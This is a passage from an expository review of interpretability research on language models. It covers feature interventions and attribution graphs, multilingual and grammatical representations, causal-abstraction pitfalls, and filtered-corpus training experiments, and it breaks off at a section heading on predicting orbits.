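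Part of the agreement between graph and experiment comes from the procedure. It holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so changes in features before that layer are bound to match the graph's direct effects. The procedure doesn't guarantee a match in the model's output, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes there as their most important evidence.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. It adds that even in those cases the method captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the examples in the paper were chosen from the successes. The Dallas case shows that Haiku sometimes uses an unspoken intermediate variable, but not how often. On the other three quarters of prompts, the model may work in much the same way or quite differently.

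### One variable for several languages

Lindsey and colleagues looked for variables that Haiku uses in several languages by asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The parts of the three graphs that appeared to be shared contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs.

They then replaced the "antonym" features in each language's prompt with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and the model produced a synonym of "small" in the original prompt's language. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Changing the features that track the prompt's language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The model therefore represents the operation, the word and the language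 separately enough for each to change on its own.

The synonym features changed the answer only when pushed to unnatural levels. The effect began at about four times their usual strength, and the experiment used six times. The shared features also had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. Lindsey and colleagues describe the representation as multilingual, with English as the default output.

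In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same holds for grammar. They studied 23 languages in two open models with eight billion weights each: Aya-23, which was designed for those languages, and Llama 3, whose training text was over 90% English. For each language and each concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe on each model's middle layer. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features with the most influence on each probe's decision.

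For some concepts, up to 50% of these features were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature listed for at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so a small set accounts for most of the effect.

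These removals show what the probes depend on, which isn't necessarily what the model depends on. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal value. They tested 64 examples in each setting. They turned the intervention off before running the probes on the finished translations, so any change in a probe's label had to come from the text. Changing one feature often changed the tense, number or gender of a translation and rarely changed the other concepts.

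For some concepts, however, changing one feature often failed, and setting features to extreme values could make the model repeat the same token indefinitely. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on what the model wrote. It is well established that these models share grammatical features across languages, but the evidence that they use those features is stronger for some concepts than for others.

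### A common format for unspoken steps

The Dallas experiment required researchers to find and label features for each prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead looked for directions that correspond to words a model could say. For each layer $\ell$, they computed how a small change in the activation $h$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

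$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The Jacobian lens combines $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, which gives one direction per token. Moving the activations along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token now or later. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens detects "spider" in the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word.

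To test whether the model uses "spider", they exchanged it for "ant". If the columns of $V$ are the two directions, the activation's coordinates along them are $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The new activation is

$$h' = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 and 3, while everything perpendicular to both directions stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

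On 50 such two-step questions, the swap made the newly implied answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains some of the answer "8".

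Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each unspoken concept by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. They split each probe into a part that 25 token directions could express and a remainder. The first part held only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from altering the relevant token directions, swapping it worked in only 6% of prompts. Most of what the probe captured therefore had little effect on the answer except through the part that token directions could express.

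A model can also use a variable in one task and ignore it in another. In eight passages whose language was never named, the researchers swapped the direction for the true language with the direction for another. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The lens detected the language's name about equally often in both tasks, so the lens alone couldn't show which task depended on that variable.

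If the directions form a common format, many operations should be able to use them. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, this kind of swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest token directions at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were nearly unaffected.

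Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings to the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience that explains conscious access by a shared store that many brain processes can read. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. They conclude from interventions that the token directions support verbal reports, multi-step reasoning and reuse across tasks. They conclude mostly from measurements that the workspace occupies the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, holds around 25 token directions at a time and accounts for less than 10% of the variance in activations. The lens can't directly represent a concept that needs more than one token, and they acknowledge that parts of the workspace might lie in earlier layers, where the lens misses them.

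### When any algorithm fits

An interchange intervention needs a rule that matches each variable to part of the activations. Sutter and colleagues call this rule an alignment map, $\phi$. It converts an activation into new coordinates, the researcher replaces some of them, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts the result back. Most researchers use a linear map, which amounts to choosing directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction also allows far more complicated functions, as long as they are invertible.

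Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer gives different inputs different activations, that for each possible output every layer has an activation that would produce it, and that the algorithm's steps can be laid out in the order of the layers. The first two assumptions mean that an activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm's variables itself. The third means that the map can also supply an activation that produces the desired output. A perfect score may therefore reflect the map's computation instead of the network's.

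They demonstrated the problem with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, they matched the algorithm almost perfectly to Pythia models that were too small to learn the task, and perfectly to models with random weights. The untrained versions of the smallest models matched the algorithm better than the trained ones did.

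### Many explanations of one small network

Even without flexible maps, a network can have several explanations that all pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is. Both algorithms are correct, but they use different intermediate variables.

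The network was small enough for the researchers to enumerate possible explanations. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute the function with the rest removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent ways per circuit to interpret the units as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

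Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training the network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four functions. A language model has to predict an enormous variety of text, which might reduce the number of explanations further, but nobody can enumerate them to check.

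These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two sets of units as two incompatible explanations, but a network may contain two copies of a variable. Still, two different algorithms passed every test, so the tests couldn't show which one the network used.

### How far do stricter tests help?

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps. A linear map can do much less computation of its own than a flexible one, so a high score depends more on the network. In their largest Pythia model, the flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned the task. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and approached perfection only at the end. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear maps, but they can't formally justify the restriction. The linear map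 also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

Another reply is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training examples. The flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with new names. A map that had found the model's own variable for the order of names should have worked for both. The result therefore depends heavily on how different the test inputs are, and a random split of similar sentences is too easy a test.

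The experiments on Claude hold up fairly well by this standard. Nobody trained a map to produce the desired answers, so the swaps themselves are unlikely to have supplied them. The "California" features came from a separate prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring their effects. The "synonym" features came from English and also worked in French and Chinese. Gurnee and colleagues computed their directions from general text, then applied them to questions they hadn't used in the calculation.

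Intervention experiments can also mislead. Pushing a feature to several times its usual strength may activate a pathway that is normally inactive, so the output would change as predicted even though the model doesn't ordinarily work that way. Exchanging two coordinates at their existing strengths reduces this risk, but the model would still rarely encounter "ant" combined with a sentence about spinning webs.

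Neither reply makes an explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues matched logic gates directly to units, without a learned map, and still found many perfect alignments. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict and control a network's behaviour. Uniqueness matters more for the claim that the model carries out only one particular algorithm.

A model can use an abstraction without meeting that stronger standard. Its answer only has to depend on the abstraction in the way we would expect from its meaning, and the change to Sacramento indicates that it does. The "Texas" variable doesn't have to be the only route from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues found that it wasn't.

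## Do the abstractions change when the training text is changed?

Swapping "Texas" for "California" inside a trained model shows that the model uses a variable, but not why it has one. To find out, researchers remove a regularity from the training text, train a new model on what remains, and compare it with a model trained on the original. Removing every direct example of a grammatical pattern usually makes the new model only slightly worse at that pattern. Removing carefully chosen sentences that are only indirectly related to the pattern can hurt performance more. Models therefore seem to learn grammar from redundancy spread across many kinds of sentences. However, nearly all of these experiments measured the models' predictions rather than their activations.

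### Removing the direct examples

*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) follows linguists in distinguishing direct from indirect evidence. "The keys to the cabinet are" is direct evidence that a verb agrees with the head of its subject even when another noun comes between them. "The keys are here", which shows agreement, and "She found the keys to the cabinet", which shows how a phrase attaches to a noun, are indirect evidence because the learner has to combine them.

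In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can learn a grammatical pattern from indirect evidence. They wrote 15 filters, each removing one pattern from three million Wikipedia sentences. They then trained small transformers, with 67 million weights, and recurrent networks of about the same size. Each test was a pair of sentences, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear", and a model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

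One filter removed every sentence whose subject contained a prepositional phrase, as in "the keys to the cabinet", or 18.5% of the text. The transformers' accuracy on such subjects fell from 82% to 74%, and the recurrent networks' fell from 81% to 58%.

A second filter, which is a better test of grammatical number, removed every sentence in which a noun from the agreement tests, such as "goose" or "dress", was a subject. A model could still learn that "geese" is plural from phrases like "these geese", and it could learn from other nouns that plural subjects take plural verbs. But its training text never included "geese" with a verb that agreed with it. The transformers' accuracy fell by 6.4 points on average, from about 86%. This is what we would expect from the argument about "axolotls" if the models mark words as singular or plural. A table of noun–verb pairs would have had no entries for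 these nouns.

Across all the filters, transformers scored an average of 4.6 points lower on the tests that each filter targeted. The largest drop was for the word "ever", which is normal after "only" ("Only Bill would ever complain") but not after "even". Removing sentences of this kind, 0.09% of the text, lowered the transformers' scores by 29 points, so the remaining text was evidently a poor substitute for the removed sentences.

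Filtering shortens a text, so Patil and colleagues cut every version, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million sentences. They trained five models for each condition so that random variation between runs would not be mistaken for an effect of filtering. Their filters relied on an automatic parser and could miss examples, so they deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

Filtering can also do damage that accuracy doesn't measure. The models always gave "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue" a higher probability than the version with "herself", both before and after filtering, but removing the examples shrank the average gap in log probability between the two sentences by more than 40%.

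### A rare phrase and its relatives

If models learn a construction mostly from indirect evidence, they should learn it less well when that evidence is removed. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) tested this with an odd English construction, "a beautiful five days", in which the singular article "a" goes with a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald found 2,448 examples in a 100-million-word collection, or about one in every 5,000 utterances.

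A model passed the test only if it scored the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions, which swapped the adjective and the number or left out one of the words. Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Transformers trained on the full text got about 70%, and those trained without any of the 2,448 examples still got 47%. Models that count sequences of two or four words got 0% even with the examples included.

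Misra and Mahowald tested whether a model can learn any word order this well. They replaced the examples with an order that English doesn't allow, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored only 37% on the order they had seen, and 43% on the real construction, which they hadn't seen. A few overlooked examples couldn't explain the result either, because the models learned almost nothing from 300 scrambled phrases that the researchers deliberately left in the text.

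They then removed possible sources of this knowledge from the training text, one at a time. Some phrases treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go". Models trained without these phrases or the construction itself gave the construction a probability 36.5% lower on average. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look much more like the construction, had almost no effect. Removing a far larger random part of the text did less damage than removing the singular quantities, so the effect isn't due to having less text. The models apparently learned something like "a quantity can count as one", which is more abstract than a shared string of words.

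Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do. When Misra and Mahowald made the two equally common, the construction's score also fell a long way. This result calls for more caution, because the score fell for the four-word counting model too. Part of what the transformers knew was therefore a shallow preference for adjectives after "a".

Removing related constructions from the training text had much less effect when the models had seen the construction itself. Models trained on the half of the examples with more varied adjectives and nouns generally extended the construction more readily than models trained on the more repetitive half.

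### Finding the indirect evidence without a hypothesis

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases were relevant. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, let the trained model pick them out. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training sentence were missing. Let $f$ be the model's loss on a set of grammatical test pairs, $q$ the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and $g_i$ the gradient of the ordinary training loss on sentence $i$. For $N$ sentences, the estimated effect of removing sentence $i$ is

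$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i ,$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the weights without that sentence, and $H$ for the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that the sentence supports the model's grasp of the pattern. Dai and colleagues also divided by a measure of the gradient's size, so that a few unusual sentences wouldn't dominate the ranking.

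The formula is only a rough guide for neural networks, so they checked it by retraining. They took Patil and colleagues' 15 patterns and filters, discarded the direct evidence, and then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text. For a control model, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Each new model started from the same random weights as the original and was trained on the remaining sentences in the same order.

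Removing the influential sentences did more damage than removing random ones for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra damage ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 of them did less damage than removing the indirect ones.

A good ranking should find sentences whose removal hurts, so the size of the damage mainly confirms that the method works. The sentences themselves are more interesting. One influential sentence for "Raymond is selling this sketch" (not "sketches") was "It is not positioned to compete with those products", which shares the agreement between a demonstrative and its noun but none of the important words. For the 11 patterns where this comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones.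 Removing sentences chosen for sharing vocabulary with the tests did much less damage than removing the influential ones.

The damage was also specific. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's lowered it by 0.3. The drop was larger between related patterns than unrelated ones (2.2 points against 0.4 on average), and related patterns shared about twice as many influential sentences. When Dai and colleagues grouped the patterns by these shared sentences alone, subject–verb agreement, agreement between determiners and nouns, and the rules for words like "herself" each formed a separate branch. We would expect this if a model learned one variable from many kinds of sentence and used it for several patterns, or if the sentences trained several similar but separate habits.

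The largest losses are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because they mostly came from patterns that the models had barely learned. On one of these, the original models scored 31%, worse than guessing. The researchers also chose the influential sentences using test pairs built from the same templates as the final tests, so some of the damage may be specific to those templates. And they didn't check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed.

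### When passing the test doesn't require an abstraction

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) used filtering to study the patterns that linguists cite as evidence for innate grammar. One is forming questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", where a learner has to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front instead of the first auxiliary in the sentence. They trained models on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by age five, and removed the sentences that directly show the correct rule.

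The table gives accuracy without that direct evidence; guessing would score 50%. The five-word model just counts short word sequences and fills in the gaps with a standard formula.

| Pattern | Transformer, 10M words | Five-word model, 10M words | Transformer, 50M words | Five-word model, 50M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on where question words can come from | 68.2% | 58.3% | 72.2% | 61.4% |
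| Moving the right auxiliary in a question | 55.7% | 60.7% | 53.8% | 56.9% |
| Which noun "herself" refers to | 52.8% | 45.3% | 65.1% | 43.1% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 77.7% | 77.4% | 84.9% | 74.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. The transformer's scores for "herself" support this, since they improve with more text while the five-word model stays below chance. The evidence from questions is weak, because the transformer scores close to chance, doesn't improve with more text, and does worse than a model with no hierarchy. An above-chance score on filtered text is evidence of abstraction only if simpler statistics can't achieve it.

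Putting the direct evidence back had no consistent effect, and the transformers did slightly better on questions without it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the removed sentences were unusually complex, so the filtered text may have been easier to learn from. Every filter changes the mix of sentences in the text, and matching the number of sentences doesn't correct for that.

### Repeated templates and learning from a prompt

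A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as pairs of verbs in the present and past tense, without any change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, is puzzling because ordinary text contains few lists of worked examples. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that models learn it from a looser kind of repetition. Texts often contain parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases that follow the same template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and, some lines later, "infant mortality in 2013". Parallel structures are a form of redundancy because the first phrase makes the second more predictable.

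Their method of finding them relies on the same idea. Take a trained model with weights $w$, train it for one step on the earlier phrase to get $w_f$, and see how much better it predicts the last token $x_l$ of the later phrase from the tokens $c_l$ before it:

$$\alpha = \log \frac{p_{w_f}(x_l \mid c_l)}{p_{w}(x_l \mid c_l)}.$$

Chen and colleagues identified pairs of phrases in training text that seemed to have something in common and were 343 tokens apart on average. The researchers replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, which destroys the parallel, and continued training GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.6 billion weights on the altered text. Accuracy at learning from examples in the prompt fell by 51% relative to models trained on clean text. Replacing the same number of tokens at random reduced it by 2%. The effect persisted when they left out exact repetitions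 and long-range dependencies.

This is strong evidence that in-context learning depends on parallel structures, but it is less clear that models learn it from them. The experiment used models that already had the ability, because training from scratch was too expensive. The altered text also contained thousands of places where a template led up to a random word, which trains a model to stop relying on templates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is more aggressive than leaving the parallels out of training.

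### The same redundancy in a different order

Deleting sentences changes how much evidence a text contains. Rearranging words can leave the total redundancy alone and change only where it lies. Suppose that every sentence of a given length has its words shuffled in the same fixed way. Anyone who knows the shuffle $\pi$ can reverse it, so for a random sentence $S$

$$H(\pi(S)) = H(S).$$

The shuffled sentence has exactly as much information and redundancy as the original, so an ideal predictor would need the same number of bits for both.

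In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on English altered in this and other ways. The models learned ordinary English better. In another altered language, a marker for the verb's number came four words after the verb instead of beside it. Models also learned this language less readily, but interventions on their activations indicated that they still developed an orderly way of tracking number.

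English might be a special case, so *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the comparison to 12 languages. GPT-2 usually learned a real language more easily than its scrambled counterpart, but it learned some scrambled languages more easily than some real ones. Whether a language is a possible human language therefore does not fully predict how easily GPT-2 learns it.

Someya and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, offer a more exact explanation. They measure a language's local uncertainty, which is how uncertain the next symbol remains when only the few symbols before it are known. Both transformers and recurrent networks had more trouble with languages that had higher local uncertainty, whether the languages came from altered natural text or from small artificial machines. So redundancy helps a model most when it appears in nearby words.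 This agrees with the theory of hidden categories, in which networks can hardly learn a grammar once its local correlations are gone.

### Does a shortage of weights force a model to share?

Researchers can also keep the text the same and change the model's capacity. A model that learns two languages could use a separate set of variables for each or one set for both. Sharing one set uses less capacity, which matters more in a small model.

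Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, trained small versions of BERT, a model that fills in masked words, on English and a copy of English. The copy replaced every word with a new symbol, so the two "languages" had the same grammar but no words in common. Small models gave corresponding words similar representations, but models with many more weights than they needed did this much less. The similarity also depended on how the model encoded word positions, and it was weaker when the two languages had different word orders.

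Larger models seem to share more between languages as they train. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed three multilingual models through training and found that they first formed separate representations for each language, which gradually converged. Some neurons became more reliable indicators of the same concept across languages. Riemenschneider and Frank consider this consistent with compression, but they didn't vary the models' capacity, so the shift could have other causes. For example, languages that describe the same world have similar statistics, so a model might align them simply because a variable learned in one helps with the other.

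Lindsey and colleagues found, however, that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features across languages than a smaller model did. If scarcity were the main cause of sharing, the smaller model should have shared more. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it makes Dufter and Schütze's result hard to extend to large models. Scarcity can cause sharing in a small network, though it is probably not the main reason large ones share.

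### Do models learn classes or individual words first?

A model could reach an abstraction by learning facts about individual words and then generalizing from what they have in common, or it could treat a whole class of words alike from the start and learn the exceptions later. Psychologists have proposed both accounts of how children learn. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested which account fits GPT-2 small, using 450 versions saved during its training. They compared the model with these theories, not with children.

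They took 35 verbs like "give" and "sell", which can introduce a recipient ("gave the money to the family"), and 36 verbs like "go" and "walk", which introduce a destination ("went to the airport"). For each verb, they averaged the model's predictions for the word after "to the". They then compared pairs of verbs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(P) - \tfrac12 H(Q),$$

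where $P$ and $Q$ are the two verbs' predictions. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Otherwise it is the mutual information between the predicted word and the choice of verb, if each verb is equally likely.

The two classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. With two other classes, verbs like "speak with" and verbs like "spray with", both changes began at the same time. Differences within a class did not come first in either case, and they kept growing until the end of training, long after the difference between classes had peaked. Jian and Manning found the opposite order when they counted the words that follow each verb in the same training text. Verbs in the same class first became less similar, and became more similar only as the counts increased.

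Other patterns appeared for whole classes at once, and in the same order in three training runs. Within the first 100 steps, the model distinguished verbs that need an object from those that don't. It learned relative clauses ("the person that they sold the land to") only after about 1,000 steps.

Redundancy could explain this order. A fact about all recipient verbs affects the loss whenever any of the 35 occurs, while a quirk of "grant" affects it only when "grant" occurs, so training provides a stronger signal for the class. But Jian and Manning didn't change how often any verb appeared, and they concede that frequency could account for the order. Their counting model rules out only one kind of learning from individual words.

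### Which abstractions have causal evidence from data?

The evidence is strongest for grammatical agreement. Removing selected sentences from the training text weakens it much more than removing comparable random sentences, and models still apply it to nouns they have never seen as subjects. The evidence is similar for the rules for "herself" and the construction in "a beautiful five days". There is also causal evidence for in-context learning, although the experiment disrupted an ability the model already had. For the circular representation of the months, the only causal evidence comes from word embeddings.

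The evidence linking many variables inside large models to particular regularities in the training text is still only correlational. These variables include the unspoken "Texas" and the concepts shared across languages. Interventions show that the models use these variables, but nobody can easily retrain Claude without the sentences that connect Dallas to Texas and check whether it still represents "Texas" as an intermediate step.

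Even for agreement, these studies tested the model's features and its training text separately. Solinsky and Pakhomov changed features for the plural in a model trained on ordinary text and saw the verb change. Patil and colleagues and Dai and colleagues trained models on changed text but looked only at which sentences those models preferred. A model trained on filtered text might have a weaker variable for number, or it might have the same variable but fail to connect it to the verb. Telling these apart would require repeating the feature experiments on the retrained models.

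## Can a model's concepts be inferred from its training objective or its behaviour?

Retraining a large model on altered text is expensive, so it would be useful to infer the model's concepts from its training objective or from the text it writes. Arguments that try to do this often conflate three claims. The weakest is that a model with a low loss must have some internal structure that reflects regularities in its training text. A stronger claim is that a low loss requires one particular structure, such as a single variable for grammatical number instead of a separate rule for each verb. The strongest is that this structure matches a human concept.

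We can safely infer from the training objective that a model distinguishes between some contexts, because a network that treated them all alike would predict text badly. Whether stronger claims hold also depends on the data, the architecture and the training method. Even a model that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly apparently didn't organise them the way a physicist would.

### Different variables, same predictions

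At the last layer, a language model scores each possible token $y$ by taking the dot product of two vectors: the activation $f(x)$ for the context $x$, and a fixed vector $g(y)$ for the token. These scores determine the probabilities. Now take any invertible matrix $A$ and change both vectors:

$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad g'(y) = (A^{-1})^{\top} g(y)$$

$$f'(x)^{\top} g'(y) = f(x)^{\top} A^{\top} (A^{-1})^{\top} g(y) = f(x)^{\top} g(y).$$

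The scores, probabilities and loss all stay the same. Suppose that $f(x) = (2, 1)$. The first number encodes how strongly the context calls for a plural, and the second how strongly it calls for the past tense. A token with the vector $(1, 0)$ gets a score of 2. If $A$ adds the second number to the first, the activation becomes $(3, 1)$ and the token's vector becomes $(1, -1)$, which again gives 2. The first number now mixes plural with past tense, but nobody could tell from any text which version a model uses.

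A linear probe can still recover the plural after this change by subtracting the second number from the first. So the predictions determine whether a linear probe can recover a variable, but not which coordinate holds it.

### What identical predictions settle

Identifiability theory studies how far data and an objective determine a model's internal variables. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main theorem for language models. Suppose two models have final activations of the same dimension and give every token the same probability in every context. If one of them also meets a "diversity" condition, an invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. The condition is that the differences between context vectors span the whole space, and so do the differences between token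 vectors. Nielsen and colleagues consider this easy to meet for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, although a large vocabulary makes diversity possible but doesn't guarantee it.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) dropped the diversity requirement and proved that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such property, found in many language models, is that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest".

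We can see how this works for grammatical number. The formula for the scores gives

$$\log \frac{p(\text{are} \mid x)}{p(\text{is} \mid x)} = f(x)^{\top}\bigl[g(\text{are}) - g(\text{is})\bigr].$$

If a model reliably gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after plural subjects and a lower one after singular subjects, its final activations must separate the two kinds of subject along one direction. The same reasoning gives a direction for "were" and "was". When the contexts are diverse enough, the two directions are parallel if and only if the log probability ratio of "are" to "is" stays in fixed proportion to that of "were" to "was" across all contexts. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities could check this, and so determine from behaviour alone whether the last layer encodes number in the same way for both pairs of verbs.

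But these results apply only at the last layer. The theory allows $f$ to be any function of the context, so two models could compute whether the subject is singular or plural in entirely different ways. If a model gets from Dallas to Austin through the unstated step "Texas", that step happens before the last layer, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

### Nearly identical predictions

Two trained models' output probabilities never match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode one model's outputs with the other's probabilities. They proved that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating the models' activations.

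Their construction keeps the same vectors but assigns them to different tokens. For example, a model might have five tokens, whose vectors have length $\rho$ and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each context has one right token, and its activation is a vector of length 1 pointing at that token's corner. A second model uses the same pentagon but assigns the tokens to corners in a different order, so that no two neighbours in the first model are neighbours in the second. At $\rho = 10$, both models give the right token a probability of 99.8%, and they disagree mainly about which wrong tokens are most likely. The divergence between their predictions is about 0.03 bits per token. Doubling $\rho$ reduces it to about 0.00006 bits, but the two models' activations differ as much as before.

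This example requires models that are almost certain of every token, which is rarely possible in English. Llama 3.3 averaged 3.7 bits per token on ordinary stories, so there are usually several plausible continuations. Getting their relative probabilities right should constrain a good model's activations much more tightly, but the loss still puts very little weight on improbable tokens. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance, based on how log probabilities vary across inputs and outputs, and prove that models close by this measure must have similar representations, though ordinary training doesn't minimise it.

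The problem also arises in practice. Researchers have found image classifiers that performed about equally well but had quite different representations. But in experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, which suggests that large models' representations may be more alike than their loss requires.

### One picture drawn by two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much the earlier layers can differ. It compares two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so a single image shows everything the network does, and the researchers could also plot each unit inside it as an image.

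Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring, with no fixed target. One network produced this way draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures are practically identical, but the skull's left–right symmetry appears in the early layers of the Picbreeder network and persists, whereas in the trained network it seems to appear only in the output. Adjusting single weights in the Picbreeder network could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while the same kind of adjustment in the trained network distorted the picture.

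Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it handles one regularity in separate pieces, and "entangled" because those pieces interfere with each other. A change of coordinates that keeps the same variables, as in the example with the matrix $A$, is an unlikely explanation for this disorder. The network still looked disordered when they plotted the main directions of variation instead of individual units, and when they changed the weights in random directions.

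It's less clear that language models have the same problem. The trained network was trained on every pixel of a single picture and never had to produce another, so learning the symmetry helped it little. A language model constantly has to predict new text, so a rule that works in many places helps it more. The Picbreeder network is also an unusual comparison, because people guided its evolution by choosing images they liked.

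Kumar and colleagues infer that GPT-3, a 2020 model, used different procedures to add different objects, but their example is weak evidence for this. When asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. A single procedure that is sensitive to wording could make the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues also expect such errors to become rarer in larger models even if the fracture remains, which would make the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone.

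### Predicting orbits without Newton

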